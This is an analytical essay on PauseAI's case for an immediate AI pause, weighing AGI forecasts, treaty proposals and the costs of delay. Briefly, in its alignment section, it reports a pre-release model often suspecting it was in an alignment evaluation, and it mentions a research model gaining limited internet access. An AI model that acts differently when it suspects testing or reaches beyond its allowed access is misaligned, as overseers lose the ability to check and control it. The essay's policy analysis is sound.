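PauseAI's remark that it's hard to keep up has better support, since researchers in 2022 predicted things that had already happened.

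Alexander has another explanation, which doesn't assume people are prejudiced against machines. People may pick a wait that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and give the same answer whenever someone asks. Forecasts made this way can look accurate while progress is slow, but they look foolish when it's fast. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the typical predicted date moved later by three years, about half the six-year shift that would be expected if people always gave the same wait.

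### Why past lateness doesn't settle the date

The fact that forecasts keep moving earlier is a reason to expect AGI before today's forecast date only if forecasters haven't already corrected for the trend. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2035, but expects next year's news to raise it to 40% on average, should say 40% today. Good forecasts can still move the same way several times in a row, because several surprises in a row can point the same way. If AGI does come early, even a perfect forecaster's dates will have moved earlier along the way.

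Alexander warned in 2023 against correcting forecasts in only one direction, since forecasters already consider their own biases, and those who expect AI soon and those who expect it late each assume only the other side is biased. The warning is sensible, but later evidence weakens it. In spring 2026, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a large group of experts and superforecasters, gave a median prediction of 3.4 hours for METR's time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that before the survey closed, METR had already measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. So the experts probably hadn't corrected enough, at least for programming.

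Correcting the panel's forecast for similar errors would bring AGI closer, but not to within months. The panel's median date is 2050, 24 years after the survey. If progress is 30% to 50% faster than expected, as Cotra found for her milestones, that becomes 2042 to 2044. Dividing the wait by six, as in the worst Metaculus miss, gives 2030. Neither adjustment is very convincing, because predicting progress in mathematics too late doesn't necessarily mean being equally late about everything else. Cotra doesn't think faster milestones should automatically raise her odds of the most extreme outcomes.

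### Current estimates

The estimates below differ partly because they are about different things.

| Forecaster | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
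| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | One AI passes a harder set of tests, including assembling a Lego set | September 2032 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |

LEAP's definition is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, an AI on the market must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel was also predicting when most of its members would agree this had happened, which could be some time after it did. Experts gave that an 80% chance before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it happens at all. A quarter of the probability falls before 2039.

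At the other extreme, the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that nobody can grade the prediction without a definition. Of the report's ten predictions from the year before, two were right, five were partly right and three were wrong.

On most views, superintelligence will come later than AGI, though perhaps not much later. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that superintelligence would arrive 33 months after weak AGI, with a middle range of nine months to 11 years. Counting from September 2026, the median would fall in mid-2029. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts now think superintelligence could come as soon as 2027. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher that year.

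Earlier in 2026, Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel wrote that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. Erdil, an AI researcher, was more cautious in a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040, but Erdil still gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

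## From a small chance of little time to a pause now

At the end of its urgency page, PauseAI asks people to act on "the small chance that we could be months away", and its FAQ says we should "act as if we have very little time left". A small chance of disaster justifies an expensive precaution now only if waiting would be worse. To show that, PauseAI needs four more premises, which it mostly leaves unstated on the urgency page:

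- A treaty takes a long time to arrange.
- A clear warning may come too late to act on.
- A pause would lower the risk.
- Pausing too early costs less than pausing too late.

The first is easy to support. START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, took nine years to reach, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence. The second depends on how well people can tell whether an AI is dangerous, which also matters for premise 5.

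### How far anyone can vouch for alignment

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. If current models are safe because their abilities are limited, that protection will shrink as they improve.

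Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

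These findings support the first half of premise 5, that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence reliably. They are much weaker evidence about how likely catastrophe is, because people with very different estimates could all agree with METR. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, gives about 40% for an outcome roughly as bad as extinction or worse. The median AI researcher in the survey PauseAI cites said 5%.

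### What PauseAI would pause

PauseAI has changed the wording of its proposal more than the level at which the ban starts. In October 2024, PauseAI wanted to ban training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" under a treaty signed by every UN member. By February 2025, PauseAI was asking for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems", and for a faster treaty process that no single country could veto. It would apply the ban to any general model that meets one of three conditions:

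- It has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training.
- Training it takes more than 10^25 operations.
- Its developers expect it to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The first two limits are the same as in 2024. The third replaced "capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4", but GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, so that limit hardly changed.

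An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and the release of new models. To catch secret projects, inspectors could track chips, visit data centres, monitor energy use and reward whistleblowers. Training above the limits could resume only if developers could guarantee safety, and PauseAI would never allow it if alignment proves unsolvable. Even safe systems would need strong democratic control.

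In the April 2026 version, PauseAI names the agency AISA and adds that a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman AI even if everyone agreed it was safe, for instance because they objected to its values. A pause on these terms could therefore continue after the alignment problem was solved.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 5% chance that superintelligence comes before a later pause could start, and a 10% chance that it then kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the expected death toll from waiting is 40 million (0.05 × 0.10 × 8 billion). If pausing now would halve that risk, it would save 20 million lives in expectation. These inputs are illustrative, and the table shows how the result changes when one of them changes.

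| Change to the example | Expected lives saved by pausing now |
|---|---|
| None | 20 million |
| Chance of early superintelligence is 0.01% | 40,000 |
| Chance of early superintelligence is 50% | 200 million |
| Chance that it kills everyone is 2% | 4 million |
| Chance that it kills everyone is 50% | 100 million |
| Pause cuts the risk by a tenth | 4 million |
| Pause raises the risk by a tenth | −4 million |

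PauseAI spends most of its urgency page on the first input, the chance that superintelligence comes early. That input and the chance of catastrophe change the size of the benefit, but only the effect of the pause can turn it into a loss. Informed opponents often dispute that effect. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) summarises a debate in which every participant thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause would help. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, expected it to move research to less cautious countries and illegal labs. David Manheim, who favoured regulation, thought afterwards that the two sides differed mostly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values.

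Belrose also worried about a hardware overhang, a stock of better chips that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. If the computing power available for a given price doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* calls this a serious concern. The group would restrict hardware research too, and wouldn't lift the pause until developers could build AI safely. That answers the objection in theory, but it makes the treaty much harder to negotiate and enforce.

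Another objection is that this kind of reasoning can justify almost anything. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and to vastly more if future generations count. But a pause might also have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, perhaps by denying people an AI that could have stopped an engineered pandemic. With probabilities that small, the sums can favour either side. (Alexander thought in 2023 that going without AI was the bigger danger. He gave AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world, but put the chance of death or social decline within a century without it above 50%.)

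In the worked example, though, the chance of catastrophe is one in 200, and governments prepare for disasters less likely than that. The objection is therefore weak against someone who can defend figures like these, but much stronger against PauseAI's "small chance", which PauseAI doesn't quantify.

### The 10% deadline

Forecasters usually quote the median year for AGI, by which they think it has a 50% chance of arriving. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause, argues that when everyone's life is at stake, the deadline for a treaty should be the year by which the chance reaches 10%. Using an aggregate of forecasting sites, Colbourn put that year at 2026.

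This is better than "months away" because other people can check it and argue with it. But the sites' definitions of AGI rely on tests like those for weak AGI, which don't measure danger, so Colbourn also needs premise 3 to get from AGI to superintelligence. Whether 10% is the right threshold depends on how likely AGI would be to lead to extinction and on the downsides of a pause. A 10% chance of AGI would mean a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction if AGI had a 1% chance of leading to it, and a one-in-20 risk if AGI had a 50% chance.

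PauseAI's rule is more extreme. It cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice to act, when a deadline is uncertain, as if the shortest possible deadline were the real one. Taken literally, this ignores how likely each deadline is. A student who might have an exam tomorrow would cram tonight and never start the reading that takes a month. The rule could lead people to neglect a treaty in the same way, because a treaty also takes a long time.

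### Should the pause come later?

Alignment researchers learn more from more advanced models, so six months of research just before AI becomes dangerous may be worth more than six months now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects especially fast safety progress once researchers can study the first AGI. He suggests reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, still thinks a long global pause offers the best chance of survival. As a backup, he wants safety-minded companies to build a lead and use it for alignment research at the last moment, when they have nearly superintelligent models to study.

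The last moment to pause would be hard to recognise. METR's doubts about detecting a higher risk apply here, and if self-improvement is fast, there may be only weeks to notice it. *AI pause the case for ASAP* adds that stopping takes time, during which AI keeps getting more dangerous, and that having paused once would make a second pause more likely. Pausing now wouldn't send researchers back to GPT-4, since PauseAI would leave almost all existing AI legal. They could still study the models of 2026, and the agency could approve some larger training runs for research. But they would have to do without models that nobody had yet trained, which may be the ones that matter most.

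One compromise is to agree on a treaty now and start the pause later. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* proposes that countries commit to pausing once their AI safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable. This avoids starting negotiations during an emergency, though it still depends on the institutes noticing the danger in time.

### What a delay costs

A pause could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery, since about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure ageing. If it raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would increase the life expectancy of people alive today as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years, the chance would have to be below 33% (1 − 40/60).

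Those limits come from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting is often better, typically for a few months to several years.

A simpler calculation suggests how much a delay must reduce the risk of extinction to save lives overall. About 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.78% of the population. Even if superintelligence would end all death at once, a one-year pause would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.78 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%. Bostrom's model makes short delays look deadlier because it uses a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, about three times the actual rate. It also counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that counting future generations can justify very long delays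 if the delays make extinction less likely.

This also bears on PauseAI's fourth unstated premise. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of overregulating AI "minuscule" compared with those of underregulating it. Up to 62 million deaths a year is a lot, but it is less than 1% of the number of people extinction would kill today. Grace is right about the comparison if the pause has a reasonable chance of working and eventually ends.

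### Would a pause end?

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, doubted that a pause would end on schedule. Some bans that were meant to be temporary have become permanent, including the one on above-ground nuclear tests. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI depends on a huge flow of investment, that a pause would scare investors away, and that restarting would be hard. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

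Grace finds it implausible that people would give up something as valuable as AI forever. A permanent pause does seem implausible, and AI differs in important ways from nuclear tests, which few people missed once they stopped. But restrictions on useful things don't always end. Alexander's counterexample is California, which has effectively stopped people from building houses despite enormous demand. Under PauseAI's conditions for resuming, a pause of decades looks quite possible. PauseAI would accept a pause that long if the alternative were an unsafe superintelligence.

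Bostrom lists two ways false alarms could also do lasting harm. If governments pause too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again. If governments ignore the calls and nothing terrible happens, people may stop listening to those who made them. PauseAI has been saying "months away" since 2024, and this becomes harder to believe with each year that superintelligence doesn't arrive. Forecasters who give a probability, like Kokotajlo's 15%, lose less credibility when nothing happens.

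### If superintelligence really is months away

The shortest timelines make an international treaty look less useful. Suppose countries need three years to negotiate one. If they start now, the pause begins at the end of 2029. If they wait two years for clearer evidence, it begins at the end of 2031. Starting now helps only if superintelligence would otherwise arrive between those dates, or if the earlier pause makes a later arrival safer. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, either treaty would be too late. The chance that it is months away therefore adds little to the case for starting talks now, which rests mainly on the chance that it is a few years away.

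Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, accepts the short timeline but draws a different conclusion. He thinks superintelligence could arrive by early 2028 and that avoiding catastrophe may require a slowdown or pause within six to 12 months. He recommends approaches that don't need a treaty: persuading AI companies directly and lobbying California, with the federal government as an option if there is a much worse incident first.

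PauseAI says that individual countries should pause immediately, especially the United States, or California on its own. But it doesn't expect anyone to pause for long while rivals continue, and it warns that a national pause could let a less cooperative country reach AGI first. To limit that danger, Irving (2026) suggests in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that one company could stop training more capable models and move staff to alignment and products, then resume training if its rivals didn't follow. This could begin within weeks, though the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding.

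Better algorithms would also weaken the computing limit. Their efficiency is estimated to have grown sixfold a year recently. If that continued for two years, a training run at PauseAI's limit of 10^25 operations would achieve what would have taken 3.6 × 10^26 at the start. Progress would probably slow during a pause, but it wouldn't stop.

PauseAI's MMLU condition is meant to catch dangerous smaller models, but developers can't predict a model's abilities exactly before training it. PauseAI also wants limits on publishing better algorithms, and admits that software is harder to trace than hardware. In a 2023 essay, Barten and Meindertsma proposed a neater solution, adjusting the computing limit as algorithms become more efficient. The limit would have to fall every year, and would eventually cover computers that ordinary people own. A ban is easiest to enforce while training still needs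 huge data centres, which is a good reason to act early even if superintelligence is decades away.

### A halt at any date

Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban but don't claim to know when superintelligence will come. They argue in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building it with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both work, calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" in its *Summary* of a draft international agreement.

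On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2040 is no reason to let companies keep developing it, and another decade of failed predictions wouldn't weaken the case for a ban. But their argument requires far more confidence in premise 5 than PauseAI's does. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can accept PauseAI's argument and reject theirs. Timing also still matters for deciding when the ban should begin. On that question, the annotated treaty draft says that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late, which is also PauseAI's second unstated premise.

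### Slowdowns and pauses in 2026

By December 2026, some AI companies had accepted parts of this argument. Anthropic supports having the option to slow frontier development, and some of its employees, including Thomas, signed an open letter on pacing the frontier. But Anthropic was still releasing more capable models in November.

OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. It also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A leading company can evidently stop at short notice. But OpenAI set its own terms and restarted within two weeks, whereas PauseAI wants a halt that binds every company until developers can guarantee safety.

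The most detailed plan for something closer to that is an agreement led by the United States and China, with inspections to verify that both have stopped. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but could become less effective as AI advances. They say the political will for it does not yet exist.
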